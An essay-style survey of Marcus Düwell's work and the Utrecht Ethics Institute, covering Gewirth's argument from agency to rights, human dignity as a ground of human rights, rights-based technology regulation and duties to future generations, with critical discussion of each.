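# Human dignity, future generations and technology governance in the work of Marcus Düwell and the Utrecht Ethics Institute

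## The Ethics Institute and the argument from agency to rights

Marcus Düwell is a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. He works on human dignity and human rights, and on what they require in bioethics, climate policy and the regulation of technology. From 2002 to 2020 he held the chair of philosophical ethics at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, and for most of that time he also directed its Ethics Institute. With colleagues there and elsewhere he developed a rights-based ethics, which derives duties and goals from the moral rights of individuals. A moral right here is a justified claim that others must respect whether or not the law yet recognises it. The foundation comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves unless they accept that all other agents have rights to freedom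 and well-being.

### The institute and its people

Düwell studied philosophy, German literature and theology in Tübingen and Munich, and wrote his doctoral thesis on the relation between ethics and aesthetics. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Marcus Düwell*, he was academic coordinator of Tübingen's centre for ethics in the sciences from 1993 to 2001. He then moved to Utrecht. Utrecht University's *Marcus Düwell* dates the end of his directorship there to 2019, but his 4TU profile, also titled *Marcus Düwell*, dates it to 2020. He went to Darmstadt as a visiting professor in 2021 and later became full professor.

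The institute grew out of an older Utrecht centre for bioethics and health law, where its present director, Marcel Verweij, began his career, as he recalls on Utrecht University's page *Prof. dr. Marcel Verweij*. Robert Heeger, now an emeritus professor of the institute, co-founded that centre. The institute has also long given practical advice. Utrecht University's *Sharing Knowledge* lists projects for the Ministry of Economic Affairs and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, among others. Düwell led two research projects with Dutch public funding, one from 2011 on what the humanities contribute to practical self-understanding (how people understand themselves when they deliberate and act) and one from 2012 on whether human dignity is the basis of human rights.

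Marie Göbel wrote her doctorate at the institute, stayed as a postdoctoral researcher until 2021 and now teaches at Ruhr University Bochum. Gerhard Bos, also a postdoctoral researcher in Utrecht, coordinated the European network Rights to a Green Future from 2011 to 2015, according to an author note at The Portobello Bookshop. Three outside collaborators are equally important. Roger Brownsword, a lawyer who writes on technology, is at King's College London, according to another of the bookshop's author notes. Deryck Beyleveld is professor of law and bioethics at Durham University and for a time was also affiliated with the Utrecht institute. Klaus Steigleder, professor of applied ethics in Bochum, helped set up the Tübingen centre where Düwell worked and later introduced Gewirth's theory to German-speaking philosophers.

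### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth published the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He reasons throughout from the point of view of a single agent, meaning a being that acts for purposes it has chosen. In the reconstruction given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, it goes roughly like this:

1. I act for a purpose. I choose to act, and I think the purpose worth achieving by some standard of mine. The standard need not be a moral one (a burglar thinks the break-in worth the trouble).
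2. I therefore regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods. Whatever I may want to do, I need control over my own behaviour, and I need life, health and the means to carry things through. Gewirth calls these the generic conditions of agency, because every agent needs them for any purpose whatever.
3. I must claim rights to them. I cannot accept being without them, so I must hold that other people ought not to take them from me. So far this is only a "prudential" right: I claim it for the sake of my own agency.
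4. I must grant the same rights to every agent. My whole ground for the claim was that I am an agent with purposes, and everyone else who acts has that ground too.

Stuart Toddington of the University of Huddersfield notes that Gewirth himself counted three stages, because he treated the purpose and the necessary goods as one stage. The argument concludes with the Principle of Generic Consistency, Gewirth's supreme moral principle, which requires agents to act in accord with the generic rights of others as well as their own.

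Gewirth calls each of these judgements "dialectically necessary", meaning that a person cannot give it up without contradicting something she accepts merely by acting. The term describes her commitment to the judgement, not whether the judgement is true. Similarly, "Anna believes that sleep is good" is a statement about Anna, and it can be true even if sleep does nobody any good. But Anna could change her mind about sleep without such a contradiction, so her belief is not dialectically necessary.

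Gewirth tries to get around Hume's Law, the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, by starting from a valuation the agent has already made rather than from the fact that people need freedom. The conclusion is therefore also limited to the agent's point of view: if the argument works, every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, which is not quite the same as their having them. Gewirth thought this distinction made no practical difference, since an agent who asks what she ought to do has no better guide than what reason compels her to accept.

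On Gewirth's account, an agent contradicts herself if she denies that she has any right to freedom and well-being. By denying this right, she accepts that others may leave her without them. But as an agent she treats them as indispensable, so she holds both that she must have them and that she need not. Researchers have since formalised the argument so that a computer can check its logic, but this does not show whether agents are really committed to the premises.

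One early critic, Millard Shumaker, made the simpler objection that a person can contradict herself and not care. Beyleveld replies that people can flout any norm without caring, since a requirement nobody could flout would be a law of nature and not an "ought". On his view, an agent who rejects the principle loses the basis for any claim about what she may do, whether or not this bothers her.

### From needing something to having a right to it

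Most of the argument's problems start with the step from needing something to having a right to it. I may need the last seat in a lifeboat, and badly want everyone else to keep off it, without thinking they would wrong me by taking it.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who compared belief in human rights to belief in witches, made a historical version of the objection. He argued that claiming a right makes sense only in a society with the rules and institutions for it, and that some societies have had none. Claiming a right there would be like presenting a cheque in a country without money. He concluded that Gewirth had wrongly included the concept of a right in the bare idea of a rational agent.

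Gewirth held that prudential rights are rights in the full sense. He wrote in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* (1982) that an agent who claims a prudential right holds that she is entitled at least to non-interference with the necessary conditions of her agency, and that others have a matching duty. The word "right" keeps its meaning when the grounds are prudential, just as "good" does when people apply it to different things by different standards.

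This is a fair answer to MacIntyre, because someone can tell others not to interfere with her even in a society that has no word for rights. It helps less with the lifeboat case. Gewirth needs the agent to think that others have a reason to hold back, and she can demand that they do so without thinking this. Steigleder accepts the conclusion but seems to see the gap too. In his version, the agent's need does not support the claim alone, so he adds a premise about her dignity that he takes from Immanuel Kant.

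### From my right to everyone's

Adina Schwartz, who reviewed Gewirth's book in 1979, let the agent have her prudential right and attacked what follows. All I must admit, she argued, is that other agents have sound prudential reasons to claim such rights for themselves. I can admit that and still refuse to grant them. (My opponent at chess has every reason to take my queen. I have none to let her.)

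The defenders reply with a rule of logic that Gewirth calls the criterion of relevant similarities. If having a certain quality is sufficient for a subject to have a predicate, then everything else with that quality has the predicate too. So if an agent claims rights to freedom and well-being because she is an agent with purposes, she must accept that all other agents with purposes have the same rights. She can avoid this only by basing her rights on a narrower quality, such as being exceptionally clever. But then she must say that she would have no rights if she were less clever, even though she would still be an agent who needs freedom and well-being. Gewirth argues that no agent can say this of herself.

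Beyleveld blames much of the quarrel on the word "prudential", which Gewirth uses in two senses. Sometimes it means that the claim rests on the agent's need, and sometimes only that the argument has not yet reached other people. Beyleveld thinks readers like Schwartz take it to mean plain self-interest, which does not generalise. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) defends the step differently. It argues that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of a generic agent, and claims what agents in general need rather than what her own projects need. The same identification gives her reason to recognise the rights of all agents.

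It seems to me a mistake to treat the two disputes as separate, and the temptation to do so flatters the argument.

Schwartz is right if the agent is only demanding what she needs, but wrong if her first claim already comes with a reason meant to bind other people, because extending it to everyone is then a matter of logic. The case for everyone's rights can therefore be no stronger than the step from need to right, which is weaker than the step from one agent's right to everyone's. Beyleveld grants that Gewirth's claim has not been widely accepted. Christoph Bambauer, a sympathetic Bochum philosopher, concluded that it cannot strictly rule out other conceptions of morality.

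The applied work does not need to prove quite so much. Beyleveld (2012) argues that anyone who already believes that human beings are equal in dignity and rights must interpret human rights in line with Gewirth's principle. The American philosopher Henry Shue assumes even less, only that everyone has a right to something. He argues that nobody can enjoy that right, whatever it is, without security and subsistence, so everyone has a right to those too. Neither argument will persuade someone who rejects rights altogether, but a legislator or court bound by a human rights treaty is not in that position.

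### Ranking rights

Düwell, Johannes Graf Keyserlingk and Philipp Richter, who co-edited a recent collection of essays in Steigleder's honour, respond to the common complaint that rights end discussion because every interest group declares its own claim non-negotiable. They reply that a few rights are absolute, such as the right not to be tortured, but that the rest compete, and a rights-based ethics has to supply the principles for weighing them. They distinguish this weighing from utilitarianism, which adds up benefits across people, whereas rights-based ethics looks at what an action does to each person individually.

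Gewirth measures goods by their needfulness for action, meaning how far an agent needs them in order to act. He sorts well-being into three levels. Basic well-being covers life, health, food and shelter, without which a person can hardly act at all. Nonsubtractive well-being covers whatever keeps her capacity to act from shrinking, such as not being robbed, lied to or slandered. Additive well-being covers whatever enlarges that capacity, including education, income and self-esteem. Gewirth also holds that people who violate the rights of others may face force or punishment in proportion to what they did, and that institutions the principle itself requires may interfere with people where this is necessary to carry out their task, as when a judge sends a murderer to prison.

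A starving woman takes a loaf from a baker with full shelves. She has no money, nobody will give her anything and there is no public relief. Her right to food belongs to basic well-being, and his right not to be robbed belongs to nonsubtractive well-being. Her right is weightier because without food she will soon be unable to pursue any purpose, while he loses one loaf and can go on baking. But Gewirth lets the right not to starve override the right against theft only when there is no other way to fulfil it. If she could have earned the bread or got it from a soup kitchen, she should have done so. If this was the baker's last loaf and he was starving too, their rights would carry equal weight and she could not take it. Since neither is true here, she may take the loaf. In Gewirth's terms, she *infringes* the baker's right, because she leaves a duty to him undone, but she does not *violate*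 it, because she has sufficient justification. He still has the right, so presumably she owes him the price of the loaf once she can pay.

The ranking does not settle every case. Gewirth imagined a lawyer, Abrams, whom terrorists order to torture his mother to death, threatening to destroy his city with nuclear weapons if he refuses. Gewirth says that Abrams must refuse, and that the terrorists alone would be responsible for the deaths because their free decision comes between his refusal and the deaths. He expressly denies that the answer depends on the difference between killing and letting die. His argument therefore relies heavily on the terrorists' decision, perhaps too heavily. A state that protects people's rights protects them largely against the free decisions of others, and a murderer's free choice does not excuse police who stood by.

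Harm that may never happen raises a different problem. If I have a right that you do not injure me, I seem to have a right that you do not risk injuring me, which would mean you may not drive a car. Steigleder answers that the driver has rights too, and that a ban on all risk would prevent anyone from leading a life. People may therefore impose trivial risks, and serious ones they can keep under sufficient control, as a careful driver does. They may not normally impose serious risks they cannot control in this way. He makes an exception for technologies and institutions that spare everyone affected even greater risks, if no alternative would do so equally well.

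### Duties to help

Libertarians such as Robert Nozick accept only negative rights, which forbid interference. Gewirth's principle also yields positive rights, which require help, but only when the person cannot secure the good by her own efforts and the helper can provide it "at no comparable cost". Steigleder derives both conditions from equality. If I had to help someone who could help herself, she would have more rights than I do. If I had to risk my life for hers, her right to life would rank above mine. A passer-by must therefore save a drowning child even if it ruins his clothes, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He must also throw a rope to a drowning adult, but he need not jump into a current that may kill him too.

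The cost condition depends on the ranking of rights. Without a ranking, there would be no basis for saying that clothes count for less than a life, and any loss could excuse the passer-by.

It also limits what one person owes. No one person can feed a hungry district without giving up goods of the same importance, so no one person has a duty to do it. Many people together can do it with little loss to each, so they have a duty to set up institutions that give the help reliably and to support them, mostly by paying taxes. The starving woman should never have had to choose between theft and death. A tax on the baker and his neighbours settles the same conflict by the same ranking, with a smaller loss to each of them.

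In *The Community of Rights* (1996) Gewirth built a theory of the state on this. He argued that the state must guarantee education and employment, and he preferred both to welfare payments, which he thought would harm a person's autonomy and self-esteem if they became permanent. He also wanted workers to own the firms they work in, though he conceded that this proposal rests on assumptions about motivation and productivity that his moral argument cannot prove.

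Steigleder applies the cost condition to relations between states. In his view, a state must help people abroad who cannot help themselves, but only as far as it can without endangering the protection of its own citizens. He applies the same limit to admitting refugees. When individual states reach that limit, he wants them to look for joint solutions, starting by abolishing policies that harm poor countries, such as high tariffs on roasted coffee.

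## Human dignity as a standard for regulating technology, 2009–2017

Gewirth's argument derives rights from agency without needing the word "dignity", whereas international human rights documents begin with it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 proclaims all human beings "free and equal in dignity and rights", and the United Nations added in 1966 that these rights derive from the inherent dignity of the person. Lawmakers have since invoked dignity against cloning, surrogate motherhood and the sale of organs. Anyone who wants to judge such laws by a rights-based ethics has to explain what human dignity is and how it relates to rights.

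In 2012, Düwell began a five-year project on this question, titled "Human Dignity as the Foundation of Human Rights?". Theorieblog's *CfA* (2013), a job advertisement for the project, lists the group's questions: whether all and only members of the human species have dignity, which obligations follow from it, and whether people outside the West have reason to accept it. The group treated the title's question as open. Dignity might be the reason people have rights at all, or it might be one protected good among several, as when a court finds that a prison has humiliated an inmate. The word might also have no definite meaning and serve only as rhetoric, which, as the group conceded, many people suspected.

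### The Cambridge Handbook

By then Düwell had been working on dignity with scholars abroad for some years. The International Union of Academies had planned a project on human rights, but changed the topic to human dignity so that academies outside Europe could take part. It held meetings in Jerusalem, Rabat, Barcelona and the Swedish town of Vadstena in 2006 and 2007. The meetings led to *The Cambridge Handbook of Human Dignity*, a book of 62 chapters edited by Düwell, Braarvig and colleagues. Cambridge University Press published it in print in 2014 and online in 2015. The chapters cover Roman, Confucian, Islamic and ubuntu ideas of dignity, its place in national constitutions, and disputes on subjects from torture to future generations. The editors asked every author to relate their subject to dignity as the term is used in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

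The editors recount that while the United Nations was drafting the Declaration, the Chinese philosopher Peng Chuan Chang equated dignity with the Confucian idea of humanity. Jan Smuts, who had governed South Africa while it denied most of its people the vote, could understand dignity through his Calvinism, and Jacques Maritain, who represented the Vatican, through the thought of Thomas Aquinas. They may have reached a remarkable agreement, or they may not have agreed on anything. The editors also mention a more worrying possibility, which they compare to a Trojan horse. If dignity has no fixed content but outranks rights, a government could use it to override the rights it is supposed to support.

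In his chapter *Human dignity* (2015), Düwell writes that most people in 1948 thought they knew what dignity meant, so a theory of it seemed unnecessary. But they had different things in mind, such as a secular version of the belief that God made man in his image, an overlap between Kant and Confucius, or a condemnation of the Nazis. He therefore separates several models of dignity and concentrates on the questions that matter for human rights. Göbel takes from this chapter the point that human rights are categorical, meaning that a state may weigh them against one another but may not restrict them for reasons unrelated to human rights.

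### Rank, value, status and limit

The word "dignity" has had many meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* mentions poise, self-esteem and a use in astrology. Four readings matter for human rights.

For Cicero, dignity was the authority that makes someone worthy of honour, and in hierarchical societies it belonged to the higher estates. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron keeps the idea of rank but gives everyone the highest one. *Human dignity as universal nobility* (Neuhäuser and Stoecker, 2015) also treats dignity as a rank.

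Kant made dignity an absolute inner value. He wrote that something with dignity, unlike something with a price, cannot be replaced by an equivalent. Someone who loses my umbrella can buy me another, but nobody can make up for a death by supplying another person.

Other philosophers speak of moral status. A being has moral status if how others treat it matters for that being's own sake. Human dignity would then be the especially high status that all human beings share.

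Lawyers more often disagree about whether dignity protects choices or limits them. Brownsword (2015) writes in *Human dignity from a legal perspective* that, in the courts, liberals appeal to dignity to widen individual choice and conservatives to restrict it. He and Beyleveld had earlier called these conceptions "empowerment" and "constraint". If a woman wants to carry another couple's child for a fee, her dignity is a reason to let her decide on the empowerment view, but a reason to forbid the arrangement on the constraint view, even if everyone involved wants it.

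The Utrecht authors treat dignity as a moral status that grounds rights. Göbel (2019), in *Human Dignity as the Ground of Human Rights*, a doctoral thesis that Düwell co-supervised, argues that this status expresses a duty to respect every human being as a holder of human rights. She takes her argument against ordinary kinds of dignity from Gewirth. A mourner who keeps her composure at a funeral behaves with dignity and a drunken guest does not, but both have the same human rights. Only something that people have equally and cannot lose could ground such rights, which rules out social rank but not a rank that everyone holds, as Waldron proposes.

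### Göbel on value and status

Göbel defends this view most fully in her essay for the recent collection in Steigleder's honour, where she argues that philosophers should not have to choose between understanding dignity as a value and as a status. Her main opponent is Suzy Killmister, who treats dignity as a status and finds it "mysterious" that a value should inhere in human beings.

I may not smash my neighbour's table because it belongs to her. If it were mine, I could chop it up for firewood, so the table does not matter for its own sake. To say that my neighbour has moral status is to say that she matters for her own sake, and Göbel thinks this already amounts to calling her valuable.

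A status can also be just a position that places no one higher or lower, such as being the mother in a family rather than the child. But human dignity is supposed to be the *highest* moral status, so something must justify that rank, and Göbel thinks only an absolute inner value can. Conversely, if a person has a value for which there is no equivalent, others may not trade her off against somebody else, and this protection is a moral status.

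Göbel answers the charge of mystery by arguing that there are only judgements that something is valuable, not detectable values inside people. Most of these judgements depend on what a person happens to want, as when someone values a piano because they like playing it. An inner value is one that everybody has to ascribe, because nobody can consistently deny it.

Göbel finds such a judgement in Kant, whose argument she summarises roughly as follows. The ends we choose are valuable only relative to our desires, but moral norms bind us whatever we desire. There must therefore be an end that everyone has to regard as valuable, and only practical reason can supply it. So practical reason must regard itself as absolutely valuable, and human beings must regard themselves and each other as absolutely valuable because they are capable of acting morally. Göbel offers Gewirth's theory as a promising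 alternative, which places the value in the capacity to act for purposes, whether moral or not. An agent who values her purposes must value this capacity, and herself as the one who has it.

This removes the mystery, but it also makes dignity no more secure than the argument for it, and Gewirth's version still does not show that needing something gives a person a right to it. Göbel's essay does not solve this problem, but it shows that critics cannot dismiss dignity merely by saying that it does not exist in nature.

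### Does the word add anything?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept in 2003 and argued that people could drop it without losing any content. The Amsterdam philosopher Govert den Hartogh, in his Handbook chapter *Is human dignity the ground of human rights?*, thinks she goes too far. He gives dignity a tolerably clear meaning, an elevated status that calls for deference, but denies that it is the ground of human rights.

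Den Hartogh argues that once we know a being has the relevant interests, or can govern itself, we do not have to check whether it also has dignity before we grant it rights. To show that it has dignity, we would have to point to the same characteristics again. He thinks dignity works in the same way as duty. If I ask a man why he is helping an old lady across the road and he replies that it is his duty, he has told me that he has a reason, but not that the reason is her need for help.

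Den Hartogh thinks the mistake has practical consequences. If rights derive from dignity, then respecting dignity is the basic duty and respecting rights is only one way of fulfilling it, so dignity takes priority whenever the two conflict. What counts as disrespect is also often a matter of convention, so lawmakers may sacrifice real goods to protect symbols. He would allow a market in organs from the dead if it were the only way to supply enough transplants, even though many people feel that it does not do justice to the human corpse.

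The Utrecht authors have a good answer to the practical worry. They hold that respecting a person's dignity means respecting her as a holder of human rights, so dignity cannot compete with those rights. A legislator who wants to ban something in the name of dignity must therefore show whose rights it infringes. The Utrecht authors also answer the charge that dignity is vague. Göbel argues that dignity, understood this way, implies a criterion for specifying and ranking rights while leaving courts room for interpretation. In Gewirth's theory, that criterion is needfulness for action.

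Den Hartogh is at least half right about redundancy. In the argument from agency, the reasons come from what agents need and must accept, and one could write the whole argument without the word "dignity". The word names the standing that this argument gives people. This is useful for interpreting constitutions and treaties that contain the word, but dignity is not an additional reason for having rights.

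Den Hartogh further objects that respect for agency does not explain everything that makes torture evil, and this objection is harder to answer. Torture is evil partly because it humiliates, but also because it hurts, and a cat can be hurt too. Gewirth's ethics does forbid hurting people, but it values health and freedom from injury for what they enable people to do. Göbel allows that animals may have a moral status without having rights. What they would then be owed must have a basis other than human dignity.

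### Practical self-understanding

Göbel's argument starts from how an agent must see herself. Düwell's earlier project, run jointly by the universities of Utrecht, Rotterdam, Tilburg and Leiden, dealt with a related subject, practical self-understanding. As Utrecht University describes it, scholars study the human being as an organism, as a creature that makes meaning and culture, and as an accountable agent. Practical self-understanding is the capacity to combine such views into a perspective that can guide action. The organisers of the project's closing conference, announced in PhilEvents' *What is it to be human?*, proposed that the humanities are important because they contribute to this capacity.

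A woman has to decide whether to testify against her brother. A psychologist may be able to predict very accurately what she will do, but she cannot settle the question by reading the prediction. She still has to find reasons to testify or not, and to answer for her choice later.

Göbel uses the term more narrowly. In her thesis, moral human rights rest on the self-understanding that every agent *necessarily* has, whereas judges interpret legal human rights in light of how their own legal community understands itself. The project's wider notion could not ground universal rights, because people who try to combine biology, religion and their own experience will reach different results. But it helps explain what can go wrong when an official sees citizens only as organisms whose behaviour is more or less predictable.

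### What regulators have to protect

In 2017 Düwell applied his account of dignity to technology in a chapter for an Oxford handbook co-edited by Brownsword. He again treats dignity as the status on which human rights rest, in the tradition of Kant and Gewirth, and now describes its content as the authority of human beings to govern their own lives. He wants this idea to guide how human rights develop in response to technology, at a time of global ecological problems and machines that take over human actions.

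Regulators who accept this have to look beyond safety and consent. Suppose life insurers offer a discount to customers who take a genetic test. The test is voluntary, but once most healthy people have taken it, refusing looks suspicious, and those who refuse may be unable to afford cover. Each customer has consented, yet people have lost some control over who knows what about their bodies. A regulator who protects people's authority over their own lives therefore has a reason to intervene that she would not find by looking only at each contract.

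However, the standard does not settle how large a discount is harmless, whether a ban would work better than a cap, or which beings have this authority. The last question comes up constantly in biotechnology.

Regulators also have to govern people who do not share the standard. *Human Dignity, Ethical Pluralism, and the Regulation of Modern Biotechnologies* (Brownsword, 2009) describes three ethics that compete in debates on biotechnology. Utilitarians weigh the benefits of a technology against its harms. Dignitarians hold that some practices violate human dignity whatever the participants want or gain. Defenders of human rights ask whether a technology respects the rights of individuals. Because these views sometimes conflict, regulators find it hard to set limits that everybody accepts, and Brownsword sees no guarantee that human rights will prevail. Düwell's account does not change this,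 because even if it is correct and dignitarians are wrong about what dignity requires, they can still win a vote.

Brownsword's other concern is regulation by technology, which means designing systems so that unwanted acts become impossible. A driver can choose to break a speed limit and pay the fine, but not if her car is built so that it cannot exceed the limit. Brownsword warns that technology could replace law unless defenders of human rights set limits on how regulators use such tools. In *Human Dignity, Human Rights, and Simply Trying to Do the Right Thing* (2013), he also sees a threat to dignity in a risk-management mentality, which pushes moral considerations aside and would simply favor the car that cannot speed.

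Such a car does not obviously offend anyone's dignity. Nobody has a right to endanger pedestrians, and by Gewirth's ranking their lives count for more than a driver's hurry. The better objection is that the car allows no exceptions. The starving woman could take the baker's loaf only because it was physically possible, and she would have starved if he had kept his bread in a machine that nobody could rob. Similarly, a driver with a dying passenger can break a speed limit and explain herself to a judge afterwards, but not if her car prevents her from speeding. People can break a rule in cases that the rule-makers did not foresee. If a design makes this impossible, a rights-based ethics would seem to require some way of overriding the design, at least when lives may depend on it.

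### A donor for a sick sibling

Fanconi anaemia is an inherited disease that can destroy the bone marrow. A transplant from a matching brother or sister may save the patient. Parents without a matching child can have several embryos created in a laboratory and tested, then choose one that is free of the disease and has the right tissue type. Den Hartogh includes this procedure in a list of acts that international or national instruments forbid as violations of human dignity.

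A utilitarian will probably approve, since one child may live and another will be born healthy. A dignitarian may object that the parents are making a human being to serve as a remedy, even if their intentions are good. From a human rights perspective, the case depends on how the procedure affects each person involved.

The sick child's claim concerns her life, which belongs to basic well-being, and the parents have a claim to decide whether to have another child. The new child's rights matter mainly after birth. Collecting blood from the umbilical cord does her practically no harm. Taking marrow means an anaesthetic and some soreness, which is little compared with the sick child's life, but the donor is too young to agree, so someone other than her parents should have a say. Taking a kidney would be much more serious, because she would lose it permanently and face the risks of major surgery.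 The framework therefore supports strict rules about what doctors may take from her more readily than a ban on choosing the embryo. Her parents' motive for having her does not by itself infringe her rights, provided they then treat her as a child with a life of her own and not as a source of tissue.

If embryos have the same dignity as born human beings, the clinic may not discard those the parents do not choose for the sick child's sake, since her right to life would not outrank theirs. If embryos have no such dignity, discarding them infringes nobody's rights. Göbel's essay offers no way to decide, because she sets aside the differences between human beings, persons and agents. An embryo does not act for purposes, which seems to count against its having rights under Gewirth's principle, but the same is true of a newborn baby. A defender of the theory needs a further argument to protect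 the baby, and has to show whether that argument also covers the embryo.

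## Rights of future generations, 2011–2025

Unlike an embryo in a clinic, someone who will be born in 2150 does not yet exist, and what people do now helps to decide whether that person or somebody else will be born. The network Rights to a Green Future, which Bos coordinated from 2011 to 2015 with money from the European Science Foundation, studied what human rights require in such cases. Bos and Düwell edited a volume on the subject, *Human Rights and Sustainability*, in 2016. In 2018, Düwell, Bos and van Steenbergen collected the network's work on ethics, law, politics and economics in *Towards the Ethics of a Green Future*.

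Düwell (2015), in *Human dignity and future generations*, starts from the United Nations' 1987 Brundtland report, which defines sustainable development as development that meets present needs and leaves future generations able to meet theirs. He observes that politicians seem to agree on the policy, but the reasons for it are highly contested. Some of the policy would make sense for the sake of children already alive. The rest makes sense only if people owe something to those who come later, and then something about future people must create that obligation. Düwell finds that writers on the subject hardly ever considered dignity.

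Self-interest gives us no reason to protect people living in 2150, because they can do nothing for us in return. The value of nature itself might provide one. In their chapter of the 2018 volume, Düwell and Bos ask defenders of this view why anyone who lacks their intuition about nature should accept it, and whether we should respect a species, an ecosystem or a traditional landscape. Rights have the advantage that constitutions and treaties already rest on them. They also cover more of the environment than one might expect, since a resident of Beijing needs breathable air to exercise her freedom of speech.

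### People who would otherwise never have existed

Suppose a government keeps its coal power stations open for fifty more years instead of closing them. People take different jobs and move to different towns, so different couples meet. Even couples who would have met anyway conceive at different moments, from a different egg and sperm. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the stations had closed.

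One of these people, Albert, lives on a coast where floods have ruined the fields and the wells. He is often hungry, but he is glad to be alive. If the government had closed the stations, Albert would never have existed, and somebody else, Brenda, would have lived there and had enough to eat. The coal policy therefore seems to have harmed neither of them. This is the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous.

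In 2015 Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn, in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, gave a reply based on Gewirth. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who pursues an end must take the necessary means to it or give up the end. Every agent must therefore defend her possession of the generic conditions of agency, unless she is willing to let her ability to act suffer whatever she wants to do.
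2. Anyone who believes in human rights accepts that human beings owe each other impartial respect. She must therefore defend these conditions for other agents too, which amounts to granting them rights.
3. People have these rights simply because they are agents, so with respect to these rights one agent can stand in for any other.
4. A government therefore violates the Principle of Generic Consistency if it leaves Albert without the conditions of agency when it could have acted so that Brenda had them, even though Albert and Brenda could never both exist.

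The second step assumes human rights without proof, as Beyleveld had done in 2012. All three authors think Gewirth's more ambitious argument succeeds, but they do not rely on it here.

The reply depends on the premise that agents are interchangeable. Someone who raises the non-identity problem can agree that Albert needs food and has a right to it, but still point out that the government took nothing from him. Brenda's having enough to eat counts against the government only if Albert can be compared with her rather than with himself.

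The premise needs more support than it seems to. Beyleveld and colleagues also hold that rights belong to each agent separately, and that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. No policy could have given Albert dry fields, because every policy that kept the fields dry would have prevented his birth. His complaint must therefore be that the government created a claim it knew would go unmet. That is a reasonable complaint. A dealer who promises the same car to two buyers wrongs one of them, even though he cannot deliver it to both. But the complaint requires a duty not to create rights-holders whose rights will go unmet, and agents' need for food does not establish that duty.

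Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by redefining harm. The Graz philosopher Lukas Meyer, for example, has defended a threshold notion, on which an act can harm someone by leaving them below a minimum, even if they would not otherwise have been better off. Beyleveld and colleagues think such accounts lack the foundation that Gewirth provides.

Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn also use overlapping lives to extend duties to future people, an idea they take from Bos. A woman has duties to her grandson, who will outlive her. He will have duties to people born after her death. If she ruins the water those people will depend on, she interferes with his duties and so fails to respect him as an agent. The same reasoning extends from him to his own grandchildren, and so on. Bos's version, the "chain of status", is about institutions. He argues that people committed to human rights must not let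 the environment decline so far that courts and governments can no longer protect anyone. Both versions are attractive because each link joins people who are alive at the same time. But Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn present theirs as an application of their main argument, not as independent support for it, so it cannot defend the premise about interchangeable agents.

### Rights that nobody holds yet

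A simpler objection is that people who do not exist cannot have anything, including rights. Düwell and Bos largely concede this. They need only claim that future people *will* have rights once they exist, and that this gives people duties now. If a builder puts rotten beams in a school roof and it falls on a nine-year-old twenty years later, the fact that she was not yet born when he built it does not excuse him.

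Steigleder holds the same view. Stearns Broadhead and Adriana Placani, two philosophers who work on risk and climate change, quote him as calling it a "truism" that people who do not yet exist have no rights. Their chapter is in the collection Düwell co-edited in Steigleder's honour. Steigleder says that duties to future people rest on the rights they will have.

According to Düwell and Bos, this answer assumes that there will be people in the future, that they will need an environment much like the one people need today, and that present actions affect that environment. All three assumptions are safe enough for the next few centuries. The answer does not imply a duty to bring anyone into existence. If every couple alive today freely decided to have no children, they would not infringe any future person's rights, so anyone who thinks it would be wrong to let humanity end this way needs a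 different reason.

### What future people will want

Nobody knows what people in 2150 will enjoy. Taxpayers might spend a lot of money preserving a wilderness for descendants who grew up in cities and do not enjoy it. Those descendants will also disagree among themselves, as people do now.

Beyleveld and colleagues reply that we can know what people need without knowing what they prefer. Whatever the people of 2150 want to do, they will need food, health and freedom of action to do it. If scarcity makes it impossible to provide everything, the goods most needed for action come first, but scarcity does not change which goods those are.

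The authors hold that rights protect a person's control over her own life, so she can release others from their duties to her. People who do not exist yet, however, cannot do this. The authors compare them to an unconscious patient who will die without treatment. She cannot say whether she wants it, so the doctor should assume that she does.

Beyleveld and colleagues propose constitutional review to protect future people's needs, and weaker arrangements for their preferences. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can already require changes to a law that violates human rights, even if parliament passed it properly, and they want it to apply the same test on behalf of future citizens. The arrangements they suggest for preferences, such as an advisory council or additional votes for parents, would not include a veto. For example, the council could advise a government against felling a forest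 that people visit for its beauty, but the court should be able to stop the felling if the forest also protects a region's only supply of drinking water.

Future people have no vote, so elected politicians have little reason to look after them. But a court that overrules a majority to protect them can seem undemocratic. The authors answer that majority voting rests on the equal rights of human beings, so a majority cannot use its vote to set those rights aside. They concede that a conclusive answer would require something like Gewirth's full argument. They also leave to later work the question of when a policy violates future people's rights and when it only neglects their probable wishes. This may be the harder problem in practice, because a court would often have to settle it using forecasts that scientists dispute.

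The introduction to the 2018 volume also calls for representation within political institutions, so that future people do not depend on the goodwill of whoever governs. Elina Pirjatanniemi, a professor of constitutional and international law in Finland, examines how far existing law could help. Most early human rights treaties do not mention the environment, but courts have extended rights to life, property and private life to cover environmental damage. The international ban on genocide also covers measures intended to prevent births within a group, which she takes as a sign that the law can protect people who do not exist yet.

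The main obstacle she describes is the test from *Osman v. United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must act to protect life if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified individual. A child who will drown in a flood in 2130 is neither identified nor in immediate danger. Judges would have to relax the test considerably before the right to life could protect that child.

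Düwell and Bos expect that sustainability will require stronger global institutions with enforcement powers, but they worry that ordinary people may be unable to understand such institutions or hold them to account.

### Risks that may never materialise

Burning coal raises the risk that people will die, but it does not violate their right to life in the way that shooting them does. A strict right not to be put at risk would rule out driving and even applying for a job, since, as Meyer, Fabian Schuppert and colleagues point out in the 2018 volume, a well-qualified applicant increases the risk that the other candidates will not get the job. Yet putting someone at risk can wrong them even if no harm results. If a man points a gun at you and pulls the trigger without knowing whether it is loaded, you have a complaint against him even if it turns out to be empty.

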